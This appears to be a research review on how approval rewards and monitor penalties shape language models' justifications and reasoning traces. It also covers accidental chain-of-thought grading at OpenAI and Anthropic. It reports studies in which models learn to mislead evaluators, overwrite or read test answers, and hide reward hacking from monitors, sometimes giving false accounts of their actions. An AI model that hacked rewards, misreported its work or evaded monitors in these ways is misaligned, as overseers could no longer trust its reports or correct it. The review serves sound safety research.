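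A counterfactual test is still harder to game than an approval reward, because a well-written reason does not affect what the agent does when the price rises. To pass, the agent would have to choose by price, at least when it expects a test. If it did so everywhere, its rationale would become true, although its choices might get worse. The laboratory can guard against an agent that chooses by price only when it expects a test by keeping some tests out of training and changing them often.

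### Judgement that no one can put into words

Good human researchers also choose projects for reasons they cannot explain. An experienced scientist may feel that a problem is ready to solve without being able to say why, and colleagues may trust that feeling because the scientist has been right before. A laboratory that insisted on a rationale that passed every test might reject an agent with this kind of skill, or push it to invent reasons.

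Testing choices can accommodate such an agent better than relying on its explanations. The agent could say that its only clear reason is the success of similar projects, and the laboratory could judge it by comparing the projects it chose with those it rejected. But a good record does not rule out a bad motive, since an agent could choose well for years while favoring projects that serve some other end. Arcuschin and colleagues note that an unmentioned influence may be legitimate, and leave that judgment to users of their method. A laboratory could therefore accept that much of its agent's taste will remain unexplained, and test for influences it would not tolerate, such as a preference for projects that give the agent more computing power.

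## Whether approval makes justifications persuasive without making them correct

A laboratory that tests its agent's choices may still want good rationales. The two-reward formula predicts that an approval reward will pull the stated reason toward whatever readers like. That prediction combines three claims:

1. Approval training makes justifications more persuasive.
2. It does not make them more correct.
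3. It cuts them off from the real reason for the choice.

If an agent persuades more readers because it has learned to check its assumptions, the training has worked. It is a problem when justifications become more persuasive without becoming more correct. Even a justification that is both persuasive and correct may have nothing to do with why the agent made its choice.

Most experiments address only the first two claims, because researchers can measure persuasiveness and correctness without knowing why a model chose what it did.

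### More convincing arguments for wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of approval training, on tasks with known answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

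For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained to predict people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. A pilot study showed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

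People then judged the outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. The 10 programming evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

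| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's wrong answers were more convincing than the untrained model's to the same questions. The evaluators had not become careless, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

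Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments consistently supported one answer with quotations and statistics, some of them invented. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, an incorrect program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full test set, but its mistake was easy to find.

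As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for correct answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. On the 160 of 250 questions that people judged, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted grew far less than when the models were rewarded for approval.

Any reinforcement learning might have made the models more fluent, and fluent mistakes are harder to spot. But the control models, which had the same kind of training with an accurate reward, misled people much less, so most of the effect came from what the researchers had rewarded.

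The control, an outcome reward in this report's terms, did little to improve the reading model's explanations. Evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure", even though more of its answers were right. A committee that judged agents by their rationales might have preferred the model that misled it.

### A dispute over the setup

Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

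The model being trained saw little of the passage either. The code cut each passage to fit a 482-token limit, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. For programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense, unreadable programs.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the score for guessing. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not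 return, so it seems to have been fragile.

That is good evidence against a general form of the second claim, because it shows that approval training can make answers more correct when the grader has enough information to tell which ones are right. It is weaker evidence against the first claim, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows how many of those wrong answers people would have accepted. They also didn't test the specific reward model or the programming task. They dispute that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary training acts on the incentive to mislead, but not that rewarding human approval creates that incentive.

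According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, since real evaluators often lack the time or information to check an answer. This is a poor defense of the experiment as a model of ordinary RLHF, because the paper had not mentioned the limits and a careful developer would remove them. But the limits make the experiment more relevant to research proposals. When a committee judges an untried project, neither the committee nor the agent has the information needed to check the answer, and no developer can supply it.

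### An assistant that had the facts

The shortened passages leave open whether a model that knows the truth would also learn to mislead. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that saw a table of product features, while the shopper could see only the price. The assistant had been trained with RLHF to satisfy the user immediately. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table.

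The next table shows how often the assistant, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of the assistant's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. But the assistant also became much less accurate, even when it had the correct information. Raters' inability to check its answers was enough to cause this.

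Its misleading statements also did more harm. Liang and colleagues measured how good the shoppers' decisions were and estimated the effect of *paltering*, or using true statements to create a false impression. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, overtaking the loss from claims without evidence. An overseer who checked each sentence of a rationale for accuracy could miss this kind of deception.

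*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a similar pattern with more models, testing 17 of them on 707 political issues. Further training that made models more persuasive also systematically made their information less accurate. Using a reward model that predicted which messages would persuade people made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o. Models also tended to become more persuasive when changes led them to include more information in their messages. A rationale full of specific claims might likewise impress a research committee that has no time to check them.

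These experiments strongly support the claim that approval training makes justifications more persuasive. They also support the claim that it does not make them more correct when graders cannot check what they approve. However, the experiments concern reading questions, programs, products and politics, and the models that received approval training were small even for their time. Scientific Thinker is more recent and does propose research, but only other language models judged its ideas, so its results are evidence only about persuasiveness.

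### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) follows up an earlier study in which experts rated research ideas from human researchers and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics including coding, safety and bias. For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 experts to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones.

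Each expert chose some topics and received a random idea from those topics, so the experts couldn't pick the most promising ideas. They didn't know who had written the ideas. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each submitted code and a four-page paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

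The scores run from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried out the projects, and lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, which is the study's firmest result. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but each project had several reviews, and none of the differences is significant when each project's scores are averaged.

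The experts spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea. But reviewers gave both groups of projects the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for following the original idea, so worse execution probably doesn't explain the result.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. When reviewers read only a proposal, they often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. When reviewers saw results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that hardly improved on simple ones. One AI idea had earned high excitement scores partly because it promised ratings by native speakers of several languages. Those ratings were too expensive, so the expert who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge, and a reviewer counted this as a weakness. Experts replaced the planned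 human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas, though excluding these ideas did not change the study's conclusions.

Si and colleagues did not compare a model before and after approval training, so their study cannot show that approval training causes the gap. It does show that expert approval of an untested proposal is a poor guide to how the project will turn out. Scores before and after execution were weakly correlated in most cases, and excitement scores for the AI ideas had a moderate negative correlation. A developer who used the earlier scores as a reward would have strengthened the habits behind the AI proposals, including proposing studies that were too expensive to run.

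The study is limited because its ideas all concerned prompting, which takes few resources to test, and because the model that wrote the AI ideas is now old.

### Whether newer models propose what researchers go on to do

Zhong and colleagues studied newer models and far more proposals, but they measured something else. They set a cutoff for the scientific literature at the end of 2025 and had agents built on six language models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI and computing. They then compared the proposals with papers researchers published in those areas from January to August 2026.

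A language model first summarized every paper and proposal in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, the method retrieved the five most similar proposals, and a part counted as matched if any of them agreed with it. The idea score is

$$M = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{d \in H} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(d)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = -\log_2 p_i.$$

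$H$ is the set of 2026 papers, and $m_i(d)$ is 1 if part $i$ of paper $d$ has a match and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ depends on $p_i$, the share of human papers that match a similar human paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with a similar paper, but only 4% share an approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach, so a shared approach counts about two and a half times as much as a shared problem.

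Researchers don't often agree with one another either. By this measure, the 2026 papers match each other at 11% to 14%, depending on the area. The AI proposals score about 2%, which is 18% of the human level. They often share a problem or motivation with a real paper but rarely its approach.

This score measures agreement with a research community, not whether an idea is persuasive or correct. Researchers can favor fashionable ideas, and a proposal that matches none of theirs might be an opportunity they all missed. Human reviewers gave the lowest ratings to Llama 4 Scout, the model whose proposals matched the largest number of human ideas.

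Those ratings come from a separate test, in which 11 reviewers judged 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored only 4 points below the papers on presentation but 20 points below them on expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest on expected success, so they don't look like good ideas that people had missed. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on presentation (75 to 62.5) and slightly higher on soundness, but lower on expected success (62 to 71).

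We would expect that pattern if models had learned to write well faster than they had learned to choose good ideas. But expected success is a forecast, and the reviewers in the earlier study forecast badly, so the pattern isn't proof. The comparison also favors humans, since published papers are mostly ideas that someone managed to make work. Reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have lowered the scores. Zhong and colleagues did not test approval training, so their results can't show whether it caused the gap between presentation and expected success.

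### Whether the stated reason is the real one

None of these studies was designed to test the third claim, but two offer indirect evidence. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original reading experiment, they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, nearly always A in some runs and nearly always B in others. The models still wrote an argument for each answer, with evidence that supposedly came from the passage. If a model would have picked B whatever the passage contained, that evidence can't be why it picked B.

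The rationales here clearly don't report what produced the choice, but approval training may not be the cause. The model Wen and colleagues released from before approval training already answered B 88.5% of the time. It had learned to write arguments by imitating people who had read the passages, although it could see only a fragment of each. Approval training then rewarded the arguments without correcting the habit.

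Liang and colleagues came closer to measuring a disconnection that training caused. They asked the shopping assistant a separate multiple-choice question about each product and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, $p$. They then compared this with what it told the shopper, $y$, which is 1 if it claimed the feature and 0 if it denied it. Their index of indifference to the truth is

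$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An assistant that always reports what it believes scores near 0. So does one that always asserts the opposite, since its claims still depend on its beliefs. An assistant whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. Training raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers concluded that the assistant had not become much more confused about the products, only less committed to reporting what it knew.

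If an assistant recommends a phone "because it supports 5G" but gives a low probability that it does, 5G support is probably not why it recommended the phone. The result supports the third claim to that extent. But the index covers facts about products, not the assistant's reasons for recommending them. The belief is also another answer from the same model in a different format, so the model may not have relied on it when speaking to the shopper.

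Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs by reading the models' activations. Their probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the approval-trained model. The probe may have been too weak. Or the model may have learned a style of programming that happened to get past people, without representing internally that its programs were wrong. In that case, people were misled even though the model's output did not conflict with its internal representations.

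Researchers could check directly whether approval training makes a model's choices depend less on the reasons it gives by running counterfactual tests before and after the training.

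## Whether penalizing flagged text changes the behavior or only the text

OpenAI reported in March 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning trace can hide misbehavior without removing it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) starts from this result. Under the payoffs described earlier, a penalty can also lead a model to do honest work, and later experiments have produced both outcomes.

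Anwar and colleagues rewarded traces that a monitor judged innocent. On their coding task, the model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to hacking and hid it from the monitor. A developer who stopped the run at step 400 would have concluded that the reward worked. In mathematics and theorem translation, the same reward slowed the growth of hacking but did not prevent it.

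### The same clean score with very different behavior

That developer might hope to notice the change by watching the monitor's score. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether a low score shows that a model has stopped hacking. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write programs and rewarded it for passing one visible test. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

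Zhou and Tao's penalty depended on how early in its trace the model had settled on its final program. A program that only reproduces the visible test's answer needs no working out, so settling early is a sign of a hack. One version of the penalty checked five points in the trace, and the other checked a single point a quarter of the way through. They ran training three times with each version, changing only the random seed.

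| Penalty | Share of answers that were hacks, by run |
|---|---|
| Five points in the trace | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| One point in the trace | 9%, 13%, 93% |
| None (a single run) | 98% |

The median penalty score at the end of training was zero, the best possible score, in all six penalized runs, however much the model hacked. The average score was also a poor guide to hacking. Among the runs with the single-point penalty, the one that hacked most had the lowest average.

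The models in the better runs still hacked, and training stopped after 120 steps, so Zhou and Tao don't claim that those runs were under control. They also put only a weak limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point, a setting in which earlier researchers had often seen hacking. Three runs per penalty are too few to show how often each result occurs, but they are enough to show that a developer needs some check on behavior besides the score the model was trained to lower.

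The same experiment included a probe of the model's activations that had passed an accuracy test before training. During training, the software read the probe at a different position in the text, where its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. Every run with this probe ended with at least 95% hacks. A developer who saw only the low score might have thought the training had worked.

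### When a penalty does change behavior

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for the conditions under which penalties work. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to answer without a reasoning trace, so their monitors judged the output or the model's activations. In the main task, the model could earn full reward for a program by overwriting the tests. They trained each version of the experiment ten times, and with a simple penalty for flagged answers, most runs still ended in hacking.

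They suspected that a monitor's accuracy before training was the wrong thing to measure. To check, they built artificial monitors that had the correct labels for which answers were hacks but gave the wrong verdict at random a fixed share of the time. A model can't learn to exploit random errors. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

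The rewards in this task show why a 90% accurate monitor can be enough. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that ran earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3, a hack earned on average

$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and drew a false alarm 10% of the time, so it earned

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honest work earns more reward here, but by the same calculation, hacking earns more once the monitor catches fewer than three quarters of the hacks. Real monitors became less accurate during training. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the language model used as the judge fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs, so switching to a new judge after training would have recovered only part of the loss.

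Light penalties did not reduce hacking. Heavier ones did, but they also gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. Under the heaviest penalty that Wong and colleagues describe, 40% of runs ended with a model that returned only incorrect answers. Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs hacked on the hardest set of problems, compared with 60% on the easiest set, where honest solutions earned the reward more often.

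When a probe flagged answers, discarding them instead of penalizing them stopped the model from learning to change its activations in ways that lowered the probe's score, but hacks that the probe had never detected still spread. Discarding answers flagged by a language model judge brought no benefit.

The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In one, the model answered patients' questions and could earn partial reward for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could score well by adding many false details. The improved versions used more sensitive monitors and easier problems. They also used a more capable judge or, where the monitor was a probe, discarded the flagged answers.

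| Task and monitor | Hacking with a simple penalty | Hacking with the improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

These changes were in the model's behavior on questions outside the training set, so penalties can do more than teach concealment. But the researchers knew what each hack looked like and could count how often it occurred, which a laboratory training a research agent usually couldn't do. They also think monitoring doesn't replace good task design. The model wrote no reasoning trace, so the experiment can't show how the same penalties would have affected its reasoning.

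*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reached a similarly conditional conclusion using probes for deception in a model's activations. The model could earn reward by writing the expected test results into its code. Training against the probe sometimes produced concealed hacking, but it could produce an honest model if the penalty was large enough and the limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point was tight enough.

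The two teams disagree about why probes fail. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the changes in activations that make a probe fail to ordinary drift during training, which happens with or without a penalty. Wong and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward was enough to encourage such changes. If Wong and colleagues are right, a developer who penalizes what its probes flag could end up unable to rely on either the probes or the trace.

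In each of these experiments, the task rewarded the hack, so a monitor's penalty conflicted with the rest of the reward. Zhou and Tao cite research by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) that sorts rewards on traces by whether they conflict with the reward for the task. When the two conflict, a model can keep the unwanted behavior and stop discussing it.

### When only the final output is penalized

A cautious developer might leave the reasoning trace alone and penalize only the model's final output. lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, tested whether this keeps the penalty from affecting the trace. They trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. In the first puzzle, the model was told which objects had set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would too. It reasoned in a trace, then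 gave its answer with a short explanation. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each use of the word "detector" in the final output reduced the reward, up to a maximum penalty.

The word also became rarer in the trace, which no one graded. In one run, which the researchers chose as a clear example, it disappeared from the trace entirely. They propose two mechanisms for this feedback spillover.

The first route is shared writing habits. The same parameters produce the trace and the output, so training that discourages a word or subject in one may discourage it in the other. The effect should be weaker in a model that treats the two as very different kinds of text, and a small model may not distinguish them much.

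The second route exists because a model writes its output after its trace, so the trace influences the output. If the trace never raises an awkward subject, the output is less likely to raise it. An output that omits the subject avoids the penalty, and training then reinforces everything that led to that output, including the trace.

Suppose a research agent recommends a project partly because the funding committee likes cheap ones, and a grader takes 5 points off any report that admits this. When the trace discusses the committee, the report admits the influence 60% of the time. When the trace doesn't, the report admits it 10% of the time. The recommendation earns 8 points in both cases. Traces that discuss the committee then lead to an average reward of

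$$8 - 0.6 \times 5 = 5,$$

while silent traces lead to 7.5. Training favors the silent traces although the grader has never seen one. Training is indifferent between candid and innocent traces only when they lead to equally good outputs, and a penalty on candor in the output means that they don't.

Tomek Korbak pointed out in a comment on the note that a single forbidden word is a weak test of concealment, because the model may simply have become less likely to use that word anywhere. The second experiment used something closer to misbehavior. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones and submit its answer to a checking program. It could also open the program's file, which contained the expected answer. The researchers had made the expected answer wrong, so the model could earn the reward only by reading that answer from the file or changing the program.

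The first penalty applied to the phrase "ground truth", the name of the stored answer, in the final output. The phrase almost vanished from the traces as well, and the model solved as many tasks as before by the same improper means. Next, a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, instead penalized any explanation that discussed reading the file. The judge saw neither the trace nor the commands the model ran. During training, the model discussed reading the file less in both the output and the trace. In most outputs, it gave a false account of what it was doing in that same turn, which it did not do in the runs without a penalty.

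### What the lower pass rate means

The models trained under the judge's penalty passed 82.6% of the tasks, 11 percentage points fewer than those trained without it. In his comment on the note, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave two possible interpretations. Training a model to conceal may make it less capable. Or the penalty may have done some good, since passing required cheating and a lower pass rate means less successful cheating. He added that the judge's score for talk of reading the file in the traces had fallen only from about 0.32 to about 0.13.

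In reply, lukemarks and colleagues said that those runs had lasted only 10,000 episodes, or attempts at a task. In a run of 40,000 episodes, the score for the traces fell to 0.05 and the pass rate reached 87%, so with more training the traces became less informative while the model got better at earning the reward. This is a single run, but it counts against both of Shah's readings. If concealment kept hindering the model, or the penalty kept deterring it, the pass rate should have stayed down.

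Shah's other objections are harder to answer. The cheating took little or no reasoning, so the model did not need its trace to cheat. The experiment used one task at a time, which lets a model learn a narrow trick. And the researchers had made honest success impossible, so no penalty could have led the model to it. The experiment shows that the text can change while the behavior stays the same, but it can't show how often a penalty on outputs would improve behavior in a task where honesty can succeed.

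The researchers said they hadn't searched hard for their result. They used the first forbidden words they tried, but needed a few attempts to find instructions that made the judge's penalty on the output work sensibly.

### Concealment on tasks outside the training set

If a model learned only to avoid one subject on one task, a developer could limit the damage by monitoring other tasks. Zhou and Tao cite an experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) that tested whether concealment spreads. The experiment used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every question came with leaked information, such as a grader's score for each option or the user's opinion, and instructions to ignore it. The models were rewarded for using the information anyway.

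A language model acted as overseer and penalized any mention of this. In some runs it penalized mentions in the reasoning trace, and in others only those in a summary that the model being trained wrote for the user after its trace. The researchers trained the model on three of the sets, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested it on the fourth. They rotated which set they left out and repeated the training with four random seeds. They also tested the model on medical questions in which the user held a false and dangerous belief.

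When the penalty applied to the trace, the models used the leaked information on nearly every training question, and the monitor flagged almost none of the traces. In the clearest runs, the models also chose the improper answer on the set left out of training and on the medical questions, and their traces didn't disclose why. They had never received a reward or a penalty on those questions. A penalty that applied only to the summary could produce the same pattern.

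The training questions marked off the leaked information with special formatting, so the models might have learned a rule about the formatting. To check, the researchers rewrote the test questions in ordinary prose. The concealment then carried over less strongly. For the larger model trained with a penalty on its trace, it appeared on only two of the four held-out sets.

The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, so they establish that concealment can spread but not how often it does. Both models are small and come from one family. The questions were artificial, the improper answer was easy to identify, and choosing it took no reasoning. The experiment therefore does not test the argument from necessity that Korbak and colleagues made about harder tasks. The penalty on summaries was also stricter than the penalty on traces, so the two cannot be compared fairly.

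Even with those limits, the finding weakens the case for penalizing suspicious text on a few well-understood tasks and trusting the traces everywhere else. If concealment can spread from multiple-choice questions to medical advice, developers need to check the traces on those other tasks too.

### Two remedies for spillover

Shared parameters are one cause of spillover, so one remedy is to stop sharing them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposed using one model to reason and another to present. lukemarks and colleagues call these the Mind and the Face. The Mind writes the trace, and the Face reads it and writes the output. Because the two are trained as separate models, a penalty on a word in the output cannot change the Mind's vocabulary through shared parameters.

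The results varied widely. In the detector puzzle, the separation sometimes preserved the word in the trace. In 5 of 10 runs of the checking-program task, the phrase "ground truth" was more common in the traces than under the ordinary penalty. The researchers call this some positive evidence for the technique and describe their version as very naive. Using two models also made training take about 30% longer for the same number of episodes in the experiment with the judge, although a smaller Face might reduce the extra time.

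The second route remains even when the Mind and the Face are separate models. The Mind still gets more reward when the Face's output avoids the penalty, so training favors traces that avoid subjects the Face might be penalized for mentioning. This may cause some of the failures.

*Reward targeting* addresses that route by changing which part of the text each reward can affect. Let $T$ be the reward for the task, $P$ the penalty on the output, $x$ the prompt, $z$ the trace and $y$ the output. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change to the model after one attempt is proportional to

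$$(T-P)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + (T-P)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x,z).$$

The first $\nabla$ term is the adjustment to the parameters that makes the trace more likely, and the second is the adjustment that makes the output more likely after that trace. Ordinary training multiplies both by the full reward. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the first:

$$T\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + (T-P)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x,z).$$

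In the funding committee example, both kinds of trace are now worth 8 points, so leaving the admission out of the trace gains nothing. Only the report loses 5 points for its admission. But if a single model writes both texts, the second term still adjusts the parameters they share, so the first route stays open. The two remedies therefore work best together.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, by the same team, reports that its two mitigations achieved a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, so a developer would not have to sacrifice one for the other. This result is more favorable than the mixed runs in the research note, but it doesn't show that the mitigations would work in a much larger model or under the many overlapping rewards that commercial developers use.

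Reward targeting also needs a reward that can be split into a task score and a penalty. If a grader gives a report one overall mark, nobody can tell how much of it was for the content and how much for leaving out something unattractive. Korbak suggested a different way to separate the trace from the output, by giving each its own vocabulary. A penalty on an output word would then have less effect on the words available to the trace.

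### Polishing a research agent's report

Because of feedback spillover, training a research agent to write better reports may also change its private reasoning trace, even if graders never see that trace. If an agent gets less reward whenever its report admits to following the committee's tastes, it may stop mentioning those tastes in its trace while they continue to influence its choices. This would break no rule about what graders can see, unlike the accidental grading of traces that OpenAI has disclosed.

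It would also spoil the committee's comparison of the trace with the report. Once both leave out the committee's tastes, a reader could mistake the agreement between trace and report for a sign that the report is faithful.

None of these experiments trained a research agent, so this is an inference from small models on simple tasks. Those tasks do resemble research taste in one way: the models could hack without writing out their reasoning, and an agent can probably favor fashionable topics without doing so either. Rewards on the output can therefore remove mentions of hacking or fashionability from the trace with little loss of performance.

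The risk also depends on what readers reward. If they prefer reports with clearer structure, the agent has no reason to hide anything in its trace. If they mark down a report for admitting that a famous laboratory's name influenced the choice, they apply the same kind of penalty as the judge in the checking-program experiment. A laboratory could reduce the risk by telling its graders not to penalize admissions, and by correcting unwanted influences on the choice itself.

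Reward targeting fits this case fairly well because the laboratory already has two separate rewards. The outcome reward could train the trace and the recommendation, and the approval reward could train only the words of the report. But splitting the agent into a Mind and a Face would leave the Face explaining a choice that another model made, and the approval reward would still push its explanation toward whatever readers like. The trace might stay candid while the report became less faithful, so overseers would have to read the trace and treat the report as a presentation of it.

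A laboratory could check for spillover by running counterfactual tests before and after it trains the agent to write better reports. If a line about the committee's preferences changes just as many recommendations after training but fewer traces mention it, the training has changed the text but not the behavior.

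## How much grading does it take? The accidental cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

When researchers taught small models to hide reward hacking, they applied the penalty throughout training. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed milder cases in 2026. During a small part of training, both companies accidentally showed graders the models' reasoning traces along with the work to be scored. How much harm this did depends on how strongly the traces affected the scores and how much training the models went through. Outsiders have only a rough limit on the effect, and OpenAI keeps the amount of training secret.

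### What the companies disclosed

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The error affected only three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the code included reward models trained on people's preferences, so part of the exposure amounted to an approval reward on the trace. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

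*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a commentary from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two similar mistakes Anthropic had made earlier. For Opus 4.6, a separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The Claude Opus 4 case seems to have happened because Anthropic had no clear position on whether to avoid training on traces.

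The commentary praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its own traces out of training. In May, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen traces while it trained several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It found the problem by running an automatic detection system, which it had built, on past training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood's response, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

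Anthropic then found more exposure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August estimates of 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview and smaller shares for five other models, four of them newer. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than the earlier one, but it seems to count only exposed episodes that Anthropic went on to train on, so it may not be a correction. The company also acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone, so the true shares could be higher.

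### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

In one of several checks for damage, OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without the trace. Language-model graders don't agree perfectly even when they see the same text, so for a baseline OpenAI compared two graders that couldn't see the trace and had slightly different instructions. These two disagreed about as often as a grader that saw the trace disagreed with one that didn't, so seeing the trace had no more visible effect than a small change in the wording of the instructions.

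OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which stayed fairly steady over the affected stages of training. This helps to rule out severe damage, but other changes during those stages could have improved the score and offset damage from the exposure. OpenAI therefore repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the exposure had not affected the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

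OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests, so other researchers can run some of the same measurements. Some of the tests rely on private or restricted data.

The company also ran separate experiments that varied the pressure on traces and looked for changes in particular properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. The amounts of reinforcement learning it tried did not change these properties. All but one of the experiments applied pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model had.

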